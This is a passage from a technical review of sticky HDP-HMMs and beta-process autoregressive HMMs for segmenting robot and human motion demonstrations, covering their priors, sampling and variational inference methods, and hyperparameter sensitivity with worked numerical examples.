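The earliest version of this model, the infinite HMM that Beal and colleagues published in 2002, already included stickiness. It chooses the next state at two levels. Usually it repeats an earlier transition from the current state, with probability proportional to how often that transition has occurred, plus extra weight for staying. Otherwise an "oracle" either picks an existing state in proportion to how often it has picked that state before, regardless of the current state, or introduces a new one. The oracle corresponds to the shared list β, and the extra weight for staying is the forerunner of κ.

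Beal and colleagues tested the model on 30 copies of the string ABCDEFEDCB. They started it with between one and 128 states, and the number always settled at ten, occasionally moving to nine or eleven. Ten is correct even though the string has only six letters, because B, C, D and E each appear twice, followed by a different letter each time. Order could distinguish grasping from releasing in the same way, if it is regular enough.

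Teh and colleagues showed that averaging out β and the rows of a hierarchical Dirichlet process gives the two-level rule. This gave the model a proper Bayesian form, so it could be fitted with standard methods instead of the approximation Beal and colleagues had used. Teh and colleagues' HDP-HMM left out the extra weight for staying in the same state. After training on 20 sentences, it predicted letters in sentences from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* better than conventional HMMs with any number of states from 1 to 60. Letters in English rarely repeat, so the test could not have revealed a problem with persistence. Fox and colleagues restored the extra weight within the Bayesian form, first in 2008 and then in the 2011 paper.

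The model uses the same transition probabilities throughout a recording, which is questionable for a task with a beginning and an end. Early in a recording, a return to the home position is followed by another reach, but at the end it is followed by stopping. In simulations in *Generalized Infinite Hidden Markov Models* (Mignemi, Tancini and Bartolucci, 2026), the infinite HMM tended to infer too many states when transition probabilities changed over time. The paper's own model, which lets them change, tended to recover the true structure.

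Robotics researchers adopted the HDP-HMM early. In *Learning from demonstration using a multi-valued function regressor for time-series data*, Butterfield, Osentoski and colleagues (2010) used it on recordings of a person remotely controlling a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They wanted to learn a policy, which maps what the robot senses to what it should do. But the same sensor readings can call for different actions, depending on the operator's current objective. If a ball is straight ahead, for instance, the right action might be to approach it or to turn away, and an ordinary regression would average the two.

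Butterfield and colleagues extended the HDP-HMM so that each mode represents an unknown objective. Within a mode, each sensor reading maps to a single action, and a Gaussian process, a flexible method for fitting curves, can learn this mapping as a policy. The transitions between modes determine which policy applies. A mode defined this way is closer to an intended step than a VAR is, because it relates movement to what the robot senses. But the model identifies objectives only through their effect on actions, so two objectives that never call for different actions in the same situation can share a mode.

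Grollman and Jenkins (2010), in *Incremental learning of subtasks from unsegmented demonstration*, used an infinite mixture of experts instead of an HDP-HMM to learn the division into subtasks and the policy for each subtask at the same time. Taniguchi, Hamahata and Iwahashi (2011), in *Unsupervised Segmentation of Human Motion Data Using Sticky HDP-HMM and MDL-based Chunking*, applied the sticky model to human motion for imitation learning. They then grouped its output into longer chunks by minimum description length, a criterion that favours the most compact encoding of the data. This second stage makes sense only if the modes are smaller than the units a robot should imitate.

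*An Adaptive Online HDP-HMM for Segmentation and Classification of Sequential Data* (Bargi, Xu and Piccardi, 2015) applies the sticky prior to video of human activities, including kitchen work. The method begins with a short labelled stretch of video, then continues without labels, adding new classes as they appear. The labels tie the initial modes to categories a person chose, which the movement data alone cannot do.

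## Sharing primitives across demonstrations with a beta process

The sticky HDP-HMM describes one recording, but a teacher usually gives several demonstrations. The simplest extension uses one HDP for all of them, so every demonstration shares the same modes and transition matrix. Under this model, two people who tidy the same kitchen use the same movements and switch among them with the same probabilities.

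Shared transitions make it hard for the model to recognize when one person does things differently. Suppose that earlier demonstrations went from reaching to grasping 20 times and never from reaching to anything else. A new person reaches for a cup and pushes it aside. With α = 1 and overall weights of 0.2 for grasping and 0.1 for pushing, the prior makes a grasp about 200 times as probable as a push. If the two movements look at all alike, the model will label the push as a grasp.

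In 2009, Fox and colleagues showed a similar effect with three simulated recordings of a single measurement. The first two switched among VAR modes with a = −0.8, −0.4 and 0.8. The third was a quarter as long and switched between −0.3 and 0.8. The tied model typically fitted the third recording with −0.4 and 0.8, replacing the correct −0.3 with a value from the longer recordings. This is a mild error, since a person might reasonably call −0.3 and −0.4 the same movement. However, Fox, Hughes and colleagues (2014) report that strict sharing can also hide modes unique to one recording and make predictions worse.

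*Mixed Membership Models for Time Series* (Fox and Jordan, 2013) describes a looser form of tying, in which each demonstration has its own transition matrix and all demonstrations share only the list of modes and their overall weights β. This solves the problem with the push, but every mode still has a positive probability in every demonstration. Other researchers have sorted recordings into groups and given each group its own HMM, so recordings in different groups share no modes. Neither design directly represents demonstrations that share only some of their modes. The 2009 and 2014 papers compare their own model with the fully tied HDP, so their results do not separate the benefit of giving each demonstration its own transitions from the benefit of giving it its own set of modes.

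### A table of modes

Partial overlap is easy to write down as a table with a row for each demonstration and a column for each mode. Here is an invented example:

| Demonstration | Reach | Grasp | Carry | Release | Push | Wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: move a cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: move a cup, wipe the table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3: push a cup aside | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

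The entry fᵢₖ is 1 if demonstration i can use mode k. The papers call the columns features and each row a feature vector. The table doesn't specify when modes occur, how often, or in what order.

There are too many possible tables to try them all. With 12 modes, each demonstration has 4,095 possible non-empty rows, so six demonstrations have about 5 × 10²¹ possible tables. The number of columns is also unknown, so the model needs a prior on tables with any number of columns. The beta process provides one.

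### Coin weights and tosses

Each demonstration includes mode k with probability ωₖ, independently of the other modes, as if a separate coin were tossed for each one. A mode with a high ωₖ, such as reaching, appears in most demonstrations, while rarer modes appear in only a few.

Start with K coins and draw their weights independently:

ωₖ ~ Beta(cα_B/K, c(1 − α_B/K)).

Each mode's weight is the probability that a demonstration uses it. With K modes, each weight has mean α_B/K, so a demonstration uses α_B modes on average for any K. The beta process is the limit as K goes to infinity. Its mass α_B sets the expected number of modes per demonstration, and its concentration c affects how much the demonstrations' sets of modes overlap.

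With c = 1, the expected number of coins with weights between a and b is α_B ln(b/a). For α_B = 2, this gives:

| Coin weight | Expected number of coins | Expected heads per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.018 |

Each further row would have another 4.6 coins and a tenth as many heads as the row before. There are infinitely many coins, but the expected number of heads adds up to 2.

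Coin weights don't have to add up to 1, unlike the stick-breaking weights β of the HDP, so one mode can have a large weight without reducing the weights of the others. A demonstration can therefore be nearly certain to include both reaching and grasping.

The coin weights, together with the movement rule θₖ attached to each coin, are a draw from a beta process, B ~ BP(c, B₀). The base measure B₀ is the prior on movement rules multiplied by α_B. One round of tosses is a draw from a Bernoulli process, Xᵢ ~ BeP(B).

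### The Indian buffet rule

Averaging over the unknown weights gives a simple rule for adding demonstrations one at a time. Take c = 1 and suppose that mₖ of the first i − 1 demonstrations used mode k. By the usual update for a beta prior, the probability that demonstration i also uses it is

(mₖ + α_B/K)/i, which tends to mₖ/i as K grows.

Each coin that has never landed heads has a probability of only α_B/(Ki), but there are nearly K of them. The number of new heads among them therefore tends to a Poisson distribution with mean α_B/i. In short, demonstration i

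- reuses each existing mode k with probability mₖ/i, and
- adds Poisson(α_B/i) new modes.

This is the Indian buffet process, which Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006) describe in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* as customers choosing dishes from a buffet. Here the customers are demonstrations and the dishes are modes, and a customer is more likely to take a dish the more earlier customers have taken it. In *Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process*, Thibaux and Jordan (2007) proved that the beta process is the underlying distribution for this rule. Each demonstration selects its modes independently using the same probabilities, so the order of the demonstrations does not matter.

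For a fifth demonstration with α_B = 2, a mode that all four earlier demonstrations used has an 80% chance of appearing again, and a mode that only one of them used has a 20% chance. The expected number of new modes is 0.4. Adding up the new modes over N demonstrations gives an expected total of

α_B(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N).

With α_B = 2, the expected number of modes is 2 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 4.57 for five demonstrations and about 10.4 for 100. The total also has a Poisson distribution, so five demonstrations could easily have three modes or seven.

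With c fixed at 1, α_B determines both the average number of modes per demonstration and the expected total across demonstrations. A task with about ten modes per demonstration needs α_B near 10, which implies about 23 modes across five demonstrations. Ghahramani and colleagues consider this coupling undesirable and add a second parameter, equivalent to c, to relax it. The reuse probability becomes mₖ/(c + i − 1), and the expected number of new modes becomes cα_B/(c + i − 1). With α_B = 2, each demonstration has two modes on average whatever the value of c, but the expected total across five demonstrations is 2.7 for c = 0.2 and 7.5 for c = 5. Niekum and colleagues use c = 1 for their robot, whereas the 2014 version of the model infers both α_B and c from the data.

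### What "few, shared primitives" means

Under this prior with c = 1, the expected number of modes that appear in exactly m of the N demonstrations is α_B/m, which is largest for modes that appear in only one. For five demonstrations and α_B = 2, the expected numbers are two modes that appear in only one demonstration, one that appears in exactly two, and 0.4 that appear in all five.

The preference for sharing appears when several demonstrations contain similar movements and the model must choose between one column and two. Multiplying the buffet probabilities together gives each mode a factor of

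α_B (m − 1)! (N − m)!/N!.

Suppose each of five demonstrations contains one reach. A single reaching mode shared by all five has a factor of 0.4. If three demonstrations use one reaching mode and two use another, the product of the two factors is 1/150. The prior favours the shared mode by 60 to one, so splitting it is worthwhile only if the split makes the measurements more than 60 times as probable. A movement unlike anything in the other demonstrations can easily meet a threshold like this, so it gets its own mode.

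This suits a collection of different tasks better than repeated demonstrations of the same task, where nearly every step should appear every time. A smaller c suits repeated demonstrations better. With c = 0.2, about half of the 2.7 expected modes appear in all five demonstrations.

In the pick-and-place experiment by Niekum and colleagues, the model gave the second of five demonstrations a mode that none of the others had, but divided the rest of it in essentially the same way as the others. They attribute this to the model's design, which lets demonstrations share modes while each switches between them in its own way. The same kind of hand-written controller performed all five demonstrations, so the extra mode probably reflects a quirk in the movement rather than an additional step in the task. The robot could not identify which object the movement related to from a single example, and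 it replayed only demonstrations in which it had identified the relevant object for every segment.

### The full recipe

The beta process autoregressive hidden Markov model (BP-AR-HMM) combines the table with the VAR, the linear rule for each mode's movement. It generates a set of demonstrations as follows:

1. Draw B ~ BP(c, B₀), which gives an unlimited list of coin weights ωₖ and movement rules θₖ = {Aₖ, Σₖ}. The rules come from the matrix-normal inverse-Wishart prior.
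2. For each demonstration i, toss every coin: fᵢₖ ~ Bernoulli(ωₖ).
3. For each mode j that demonstration i can use, draw a transition row πⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ ~ Dir([γ, …, γ, γ + κ, γ, …] ⊙ fᵢ), with the extra weight κ in position j.
4. At each time step, choose the next mode from the row of the current one: zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ ~ π⁽ⁱ⁾ with row zₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾.
5. Generate the measurement from the rule of the new mode k: yₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = Aₖ yₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ + eₜ, where eₜ has covariance Σₖ.

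In step 3, Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, which removes every mode that the demonstration lacks. Here γ is the prior weight of each possible transition, not the global concentration γ of the HDP. As in the sticky HDP-HMM, κ raises the probability of staying in the current mode.

The third demonstration in the table has only reaching and pushing. The 2009 experiments used priors with means of 1 for γ and 100 for κ. At those values, the average probability of staying in reaching is 101/102, and that of moving from reaching to pushing is 1/102. Transitions to any other mode have probability zero, so the model cannot assign a brief irregularity in the push to the wiping mode from the second demonstration unless it also changes the table.

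The second demonstration has five modes, so its average probability of staying is 101/105. If we treat these averages as fixed probabilities, at ten measurements per second a mode lasts about ten seconds in the third demonstration and 2.6 seconds in the second. An additional mode therefore carries a penalty beyond the toss of its coin, because every row must give it some probability. It also shortens the segments expected under the prior throughout that demonstration.

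Once the table is known, each demonstration has its own transition rows, and the order of modes in one demonstration carries no information about the order in another. Fox and colleagues let the transitions differ because two people may both run and walk but alternate between them differently. When the demonstrations repeat one task, however, separate rows discard useful evidence. If grasping follows reaching in four demonstrations, the model still treats every other available mode as equally likely to follow reaching in the fifth. The tied HDP would have learned the order, but it would also have assigned lower probability to any exception.

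To test whether the BP-AR-HMM can recover a table, Fox and colleagues simulated five recordings from nine first-order rules whose coefficient a ranged from −0.8 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2. The model recovered most of the true table, even though neighbouring rules were very similar. The test conditions were favourable because the simulated table came from an Indian buffet process. The 2014 paper applied the model to a larger set of 124 motion-capture recordings of sports and other physical activities and found 33 modes. The segments grouped under each mode looked coherent, but there were no human labels to check them against.

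### One rule for every demonstrator

A shared mode has the same dynamics parameters, A and Σ, in every demonstration and throughout each one. Demonstrations can differ in which modes they use and how they switch between them.

This assumption lets the model pool data, so five demonstrations with one reach each provide about five times as much data for estimating the rule as a single demonstration would. The longest recordings contribute the most data, so a beginner's short demonstration may be assigned a rule that mostly describes an expert's motion.

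When two people perform the same step differently, the model can keep a single mode and treat the difference as noise, which makes Σ larger. A mode with a larger Σ also fits other movements more easily, so it may absorb a step that should have been separate. The model can instead use two modes, one for each style. The table then has two columns for what the demonstrators would see as one step, and each rule is estimated from fewer examples.

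The earlier example of slow and fast reaches shows how the prior affects this choice. With five reaches at each speed, the marginal likelihood is about 13,000 times higher with separate modes than with one shared mode. If the ten reaches come from ten demonstrations with one reach each, then with α_B = 2 and c = 1 the prior favours one shared mode by about 79,000 to one, so the posterior favours sharing by roughly six to one. If instead one demonstration contains all five slow reaches and another contains all five fast ones, the prior odds are even and the posterior favours two modes by about 13,000 to one. The same ten movements can thus yield one primitive or two depending on how the teacher divided them into recordings, because the beta process prior depends on how many demonstrations use each mode, not on how often the mode is repeated within them.

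In the exercise recordings, Fox and colleagues found that small differences in a movement, such as the depth of a squat or the rate of a twist, generally did not split it into separate modes. But the model could split running, because some people moved their hands in time with their knees and others did not, even though their legs moved in the same way.

They suggest two kinds of remedy. One is a hierarchical model in which each demonstration has its own version of a mode's rule, close to a common average. Such a model could represent the same step done in a different style, instead of treating two steps as either identical or unrelated. The other is to group only some of the measurements, for example matching two runners by their legs while allowing their arms to differ. The BP-AR-HMM assigns all the measurements at a time step to one mode. If one person carries a cup upright and another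 tilts it, the difference in orientation alone can be enough to put the two carries in different modes, even if their hands follow the same path.

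## Finding a segmentation: samplers and their failures

The priors and the marginal likelihood give a probability for any one table of modes and any one labelling of the recordings, but there are far too many labellings to compare. A 20-second demonstration with ten measurements per second and four modes has 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible label sequences. If the movement rules and transition probabilities were known, an algorithm could sum over them all quickly, because each label would depend directly only on the one before. Once the rules are averaged out, the probability of one label depends on every other measurement in the same mode, in any demonstration, so the sum can no longer be split into small pieces. The posterior needs this sum as a normalising constant, which is why Bargi and colleagues call it analytically intractable.

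Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the sum over all possible explanations. A sampler starts from one explanation of the data and repeatedly changes it at random. The rules for these changes depend only on ratios of probabilities, so the unknown normalizing constant cancels. In the long run, the sampler visits each explanation in proportion to its posterior probability. A run that stops too early may have explored only explanations similar to the one it started from.

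### One iteration

The sampler in the 2014 paper by Fox and colleagues keeps track of the table of modes, the label sequences, and the hyperparameters α_B, c, γ and κ. Each iteration has five stages:

1. Draw a movement rule for each mode and transition rows for each demonstration, given the current labels. Because the prior is conjugate, Σ comes from IW(n + n₀, S₀ + R) and A from a matrix-normal distribution centred on QP⁻¹.
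2. Go through the table and propose flipping each entry for a mode that other demonstrations also use.
3. Redraw the whole label sequence of each demonstration.
4. Redraw the hyperparameters, then discard the rules and transition rows.
5. Propose larger changes that add or remove a mode.

In stage 2, the sampler accepts a flip with probability min(1, ρ), where ρ is the posterior probability of the flipped entry divided by that of the current one. Suppose only one of the other four demonstrations uses wiping, and the sampler proposes making wiping available in the fifth. With c = 1, the prior probability of the entry is 1/5, so the prior odds are one to four. If wiping does not help explain the fifth demonstration, the sampler still accepts the flip about a quarter of the time. If wiping makes that demonstration more than four times as probable, the sampler always accepts.

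This comparison needs the probability of the recording under each set of modes, summed over all label sequences. The forward-backward algorithm computes it. Let bₜ(j) be the probability of everything after time t if the mode at time t is j. Starting from b_T(j) = 1 at the end of the recording, work backwards:

bₜ(j) = Σₖ πⱼₖ F(yₜ₊₁ | k) bₜ₊₁(k).

Here F(yₜ₊₁ | k) is the probability of the next measurement under the rule of mode k. At the start of the recording, the same calculation gives the total that stage 2 needs.

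Stage 3 uses the same quantities to draw labels from the first time step to the last, choosing mode k at time t with probability proportional to

π(zₜ₋₁, k) F(yₜ | k) bₜ(k).

The last factor adds evidence from later in the recording, so a clear end to a grasp can help label its ambiguous beginning.

Each backward step combines K current modes with K next modes, so a pass over T time steps takes on the order of T × K² operations, or 40,000 for 400 time steps and ten modes. Stage 2 is the slowest because it needs a pass for nearly every entry in the table, whereas stage 3 needs only one per demonstration. According to *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* (2020), models that give durations their own distribution generally need on the order of T²K + TK² operations. In this example, that is about 41 times as many.

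### Why labels must change in blocks

An older type of sampler changes one label at a time. Suppose it has labelled two similar reaches 7 and 8, but both should be 7. In the earlier example with κ = 9, the average probability was 0.92 for staying in a mode and 0.02 for moving to a particular other mode. If we treat these as fixed, relabelling one time step in the middle of the second reach makes the sequence about 2,100 times less probable, and relabelling its first step makes it 46 times less probable. Relabelling the whole reach makes the sequence no less probable, but a sampler that changes single labels has to pass through the improbable sequences first. The stickiness that prevents flickering therefore makes this kind of sampler more likely to get stuck.

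In 2011, Fox and colleagues saw this happen with simulated data from three states. The one-at-a-time sampler for the sticky model split separate visits to one state across several modes, and its error barely fell over 1,000 iterations. A blocked sampler, which redraws the whole sequence as in stage 3, improved much faster.

A blocked sampler needs a finite number of modes. The table supplies one in the BP-AR-HMM, but the sticky HDP-HMM has infinitely many, so Fox and colleagues truncated it at a number L larger than they expected to need:

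β ~ Dir(γ/L, …, γ/L)
πⱼ ~ Dir(αβ₁, …, αβⱼ + κ, …, αβ_L).

This approximation approaches the full model as L, the maximum number of modes, grows. The prior still favours using only a few modes, so L does not determine how many are used. With L = 15 for the meetings, the sampler never came close to using all 15.

Beam sampling avoids a fixed limit on the number of states by drawing a random threshold at each time step and ignoring transitions less probable than the threshold. It is exact in the long run, but it can reach a sequence with several rare transitions only when the thresholds at those steps are all low enough. In the same simulation, it moved towards good segmentations much more slowly than the blocked sampler. *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2012) offers another way to keep the infinite model while reducing the problems that strongly correlated labels cause.

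### Adding a mode

The 2009 sampler for the BP-AR-HMM added a mode by drawing its rule from the prior. The new rule then had to explain some of the data better than existing rules already fitted to the data. Drawing from the prior may work for one measurement, but a first-order rule for the 12 exercise measurements has 144 entries in A alone. If each entry independently had a 50% chance of being close enough to a useful value, all 144 would be close enough in about one of every 2 × 10⁴³ draws. The sticky HDP-HMM sampler has the same weakness, and Fox and colleagues attribute some of their difficulties with the meetings to it.

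A data-driven birth move instead takes the new mode's rule from the recording. The sampler picks a random window in one demonstration, computes the average rule that the window's measurements imply, and redraws the demonstration's labels with the new mode available. The redraw may assign the new mode to time steps outside the window, or assign time steps inside it to other modes. A death move removes a mode that only one demonstration uses and relabels that demonstration with the remaining modes.

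For both moves, the 2014 sampler uses the rules only to construct the proposal. It then compares the old and new labellings with the rules averaged out, so it does not need to find good values for hundreds of parameters. The acceptance probability is min(1, ρ), with

ρ = [p(y, new)/p(y, old)] × [q(old | new)/q(new | old)].

The first fraction measures how much the explanation improves. The second, called the Hastings factor, is the chance q of proposing the reverse change divided by the chance of proposing the change itself. Without it, the sampler would favour explanations that are likely to be proposed over those that are probable.

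### Splitting and merging

Birth and death moves affect only one demonstration. Suppose the sampler has labeled the reaches in three demonstrations as mode 7 and those in two others as mode 8, although one rule would fit all five nearly as well as two. Each rule fits its own demonstrations best, so moving one demonstration to the other mode makes the fit worse. A merge changes all five at once and lets the shared rule adapt to them.

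To choose a split or merge, the sampler picks two demonstrations at random and one mode from each. It is more likely to pick a pair of modes whose data fit well under one rule. If the modes differ, it proposes merging them; if they are the same, it proposes splitting that mode in two. In a split, each of the two chosen demonstrations provides the starting data for one new mode. The sampler then visits the other affected demonstrations in random order. It assigns one or both of the new modes to each demonstration, relabels it, and updates the two rules before moving on.

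The Hastings factor makes merges hard to accept. If six demonstrations use the merged mode, undoing the merge means recovering one particular arrangement out of roughly 3⁶ = 729, since each demonstration could have had the first mode, the second, or both. A merge that makes the explanation 100 times as probable would therefore have an acceptance probability of roughly 100/729, or 14%.

Annealing weakens this penalty early in the run by raising the Hastings factor to a power that grows from 0 to 1 over the first several thousand iterations. At a power of 1/2, the penalty in the example falls from 729 to 27, and the sampler always accepts the merge. Until the power reaches 1, the sampler searches for good explanations but does not draw valid samples from the posterior, so these early iterations must be discarded.

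### Comparing the samplers

Fox and colleagues ran 25 chains, or independent runs, of each method for ten hours on the six exercise recordings. Each chain completed at least 10,000 iterations.

| Source of new modes | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules drawn from the prior (2009) | Five separate modes per recording | No chain came close to a good segmentation |
| Data-driven births and split-merge moves, without annealing (2014) | One mode shared by all recordings | Slower on average than with annealing |
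| The same moves with annealing (2014) | One mode shared by all recordings | Most chains reached good segmentations in under two hours |

The older method started with 30 modes because it rarely created useful new ones when it started with just one. Even its most probable result used several modes for arm circles and several for jogging, while the annealed sampler used one main mode for each. A split-merge sampler that started with the same 30 modes merged the redundant ones, so the older method's extra modes came from its starting point, and its small moves could not remove them. On the larger set of 124 recordings, initializing it the same way would have meant starting with more than 600 modes.

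Better sampling did not remove all the error, and runs started from human labels suggest that much of the remainder comes from the model.

### Variational and parallel methods

Variational inference replaces random sampling with optimisation. It searches a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior by maximising a lower bound on the log probability of the data. *Scalable Adaptation of State Complexity for Nonparametric Hidden Markov Models* (Hughes, Stephenson and Sudderth, 2015) introduced a version for the sticky HDP-HMM that can add, merge and delete modes. The algorithm accepts a change only if the bound for the whole dataset improves. Earlier variational methods used a single estimate of the overall mode weights β, so their objective was not a true bound and could favour redundant modes.

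Hughes and colleagues tested how well different methods remove redundant modes. They simulated 32 sequences from eight well-separated states and started each method with 50 modes. These are the results without stickiness:

| Method | Passes through the data | Time | Modes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, no moves that remove modes | 2,000 | 359 minutes | 47 |
| Blocked sampler | 2,000 | 74 minutes | 10 |
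| Variational, with merges and deletions | 100 | 5 minutes | 8 |

The first method processed random subsets of the data, as is common with large datasets. It started with 50 modes and had no effective way to remove them, so we can learn almost nothing about the data from the 47 that remained.

On the six exercise recordings, the best variational run had a Hamming error of 30% with 13 modes, and the blocked sampler's best run had 49% with 29 modes. These errors are not comparable with the BP-AR-HMM's error of nearly 20%, because several modes could match the same human label. The variational method can still stop at a local optimum, and its approximation may make its uncertainty estimates inaccurate.

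The algorithm also scales well because it stores summary statistics for each batch of sequences, so it can update one batch without revisiting the others, and because it can label several sequences in parallel. Parallel processing made the labelling step about 25 times faster on genome data with 15.4 million observations. Hughes and colleagues released their Python code, and *Endowing Robots with Longer-term Autonomy by Recovering from External Disturbances in Manipulation* (2018) uses their algorithm to fit sticky HDP-HMMs with VAR emissions for classifying disturbances.

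### Choosing one segmentation

A sampler produces thousands of segmentations, but a robot usually needs one. Two ways to choose it, both already used on the meetings, are to keep the sample with the highest likelihood, which tends to favour extra modes, or the sample with the smallest average Hamming distance to the others. For the sticky model, they gave similar errors of 19.37% and 19.01%. Averaging the labels does not work, because mode numbers are arbitrary and can change from one sample to the next.

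Niekum and colleagues ran the sampler ten times for 1,000 iterations each and kept the run with the highest log likelihood of the feature settings (the table of modes). They describe the runs as very consistent but give no measure of agreement. The most specific evidence comes from the whiteboard task, where one demonstration ended with the robot lifting the marker above its head. That movement had its own mode in all 50 trial segmentations.

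Inference for the seven whiteboard demonstrations took several minutes on a laptop. When a user later added corrections, Niekum and colleagues segmented everything from scratch to avoid biasing the sampler towards the old result. *Incremental Task Modification via Corrective Demonstrations*, a later paper by Gutierrez, Chu and colleagues, including Niekum, criticises this approach for needing a lot of computation and points out that it has no rule for when to stop.

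Keeping only one sample also discards the uncertainty. Suppose 60 of 100 samples put reaching and drawing in the same mode and 40 separate them. The chosen segmentation would show a single mode, with no sign that the evidence was nearly balanced. The share of samples that put two segments in the same mode does not depend on the label numbers, so a robot could use it to decide when to ask for another demonstration.

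The discarded samples can be useful. Someone with the correct labels could have reduced the error to 14.61% by picking the best of the five most likely samples for each meeting. No one can make that choice reliably without the labels, but Fox and colleagues suggest that offering several segmentations could be useful in practice.

### When a sampler failure looks like a finding

A sampler that starts with separate modes for every recording and cannot merge them would produce much the same redundant jogging modes even if everyone jogged identically. The modes could easily have been mistaken for evidence that each person jogs differently, especially since some people's running did differ in the exercise recordings.

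The opposite mistake occurred in the one meeting that needed a run five times as long as the others, where two speakers had very similar voices. Many chains merged speakers, so the sample that agreed best with the others was also wrong, while the most likely sample had a very low error. Agreement between chains is weak evidence if they all tend to fail to create the same mode. In a robot task, this failure could wrongly suggest that two steps use the same movement.

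The extra mode in one of Niekum and colleagues' pick-and-place demonstrations could be a quirk of the movement or a leftover that the sampler failed to remove. One could check directly by merging it with the most similar mode, relabelling the demonstration, and comparing the joint probabilities before and after. If the merge raises the probability, the sampler missed a better explanation. If the merge lowers it, the separate mode is more probable under the model than that merge, but the demonstrator may still not have intended a separate step.

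## How the hyperparameters move the cuts

The recording and the hyperparameters, the numbers that fix the priors, determine whether two stretches of movement end up in one mode or two. Some hyperparameters affect the cuts far more than others. The concentration parameters are among those with the least effect, even though they seem to control the number of modes.

### The odds of splitting a mode

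Suppose two sets of measurements, Y_a and Y_b, could share one mode or have a mode each. The log posterior odds in favour of two modes are a sum of three terms:

ln [m(Y_a) m(Y_b) / m(Y_a, Y_b)] + ln [P(two modes) / P(one mode)] + ln [P(labels | two modes) / P(labels | one mode)].

The gain in fit, the prior on the number of modes, and the penalty for switching are all in nats. Adding 2.3 nats multiplies the odds by ten.

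The marginal likelihood m already includes a penalty for fitting another rule. BIC approximates this penalty as half the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of time steps. A first-order VAR on eight measurements has 100 parameters, so the penalty for a new mode with 200 time steps is about ½ × 100 × ln 200, or 265 nats. To offset it, the new rule must make each of those time steps about 3.8 times as probable. With a single measurement, a rule has two parameters and the penalty is only 5.3 nats.

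The prior on the number of modes is much weaker. In the earlier example with five demonstrations, α_B = 2 and c = 1, the beta process favoured one shared reaching mode over two by 60 to one, or 4.1 nats. Raising α_B tenfold reduces the penalty for each extra mode by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. α_B would have to rise by a factor of about 10¹¹⁵ to offset 265 nats. In the HDP-HMM, raising the global concentration γ tenfold has the same effect per mode for a fixed number of draws from the shared list.

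With the earlier average probabilities of 0.92 for staying and 0.02 for moving to a particular other mode (α = 1, κ = 9, β = 0.2), each switch also lowers the log probability of the mode sequence by about ln(0.92/0.02), or 3.8 nats, relative to staying.

A mode can be split without adding switches. If half the reaches in a recording become a separate mode, the cuts stay where they were. But dividing each reach into acceleration and deceleration adds a cut to every reach, which lowers the log probability by 38 nats for ten reaches. So κ mostly controls how finely the model cuts, while α_B and γ mostly control whether similar segments share a label. The VAR prior affects both.

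### How far each setting moves the odds

The 265 nats is a total and the 2.3 is a change, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Even a large penalty makes no difference to the result if the gain in fit is 1,000 nats. It is fairer to compare how far a plausible change in each setting moves the odds.

| Change | Effect on the log odds of an extra mode |
|---|---|
| α_B, or γ in the HDP-HMM, from 2 to 20 | +2.3 nats |
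| c from 0.2 to 5, for the reaching mode in five demonstrations | +6.4 nats |
| κ from 9 to 90 | −2.3 nats for each added switch |
| α from 1 to 10, with κ still 9 | +2.1 nats for each added switch |
| L from 0.1 to 1 times the identity matrix, with eight measurements | up to +74 nats |

The value for L comes from the factor [det(L)/det(P)]^(d/2) in the marginal likelihood. As long as the data outweigh L, a tenfold increase in L adds (d²/2) ln 10 nats per mode to the log marginal likelihood, which is 1.2 nats for one measurement and 74 for eight. A smaller L makes the prior vaguer, spreading its probability over many rules that fit nothing, so each new mode incurs a larger penalty. Loosening this prior to "let the data decide" therefore makes new modes harder to add.

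Published settings for L vary this much. L was 0.1 times the identity matrix for the exercise recordings, while *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* used the equivalent of the identity matrix for mouse videos. It also scaled the measurements differently and set S₀ to 0.75 times the covariance of the measurements, not of their first differences. A value copied from one paper to another can therefore mean something quite different.

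The table gives the effects of κ and α under prior averages, and these effects shrink as transitions accumulate. In the earlier example, a mode had 95 stays in 100 transitions. If the other five all went to one mode, raising κ from 9 to 90 adds only 0.6 nats to the penalty for another switch to that mode. κ has much effect on a long recording only if it is comparable to the number of transitions out of each mode.

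### Expected noise and sampling rate

Raising S₀, the expected noise, can make separate modes either more or less likely. Suppose a person wipes a tabletop with five slow strokes and then five fast ones. Like the reaches in the earlier example, each stroke runs between −10 and 10, taking 20 steps if slow and 10 if fast. The table gives the log odds for separate slow and fast modes, with L = 0.1 and n₀ = 3, leaving out the prior on the number of modes.

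| S₀ | Fit alone | With one switch, κ = 9 | With one switch, κ = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 9.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 1.0 | −2.8 | −5.1 |

A very small S₀ concentrates the prior on almost no noise, which penalizes every mode for the noise it has. When S₀ is very large, the difference between the two speeds is small relative to the noise the prior allows, and the strokes merge. The two values Fox and colleagues used, 0.75 and 5, give similar results here, but the noise in a real recording could easily put them on opposite sides of the peak.

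The order of the strokes matters more than either of those values. If the person alternates between slow and fast strokes, giving each speed its own mode takes nine switches instead of one. With S₀ = 0.75 and κ = 9, the log odds of separate modes fall from 5.7 to −25, and all ten strokes share a mode, even though the person may have meant the same two kinds of stroke in both cases.

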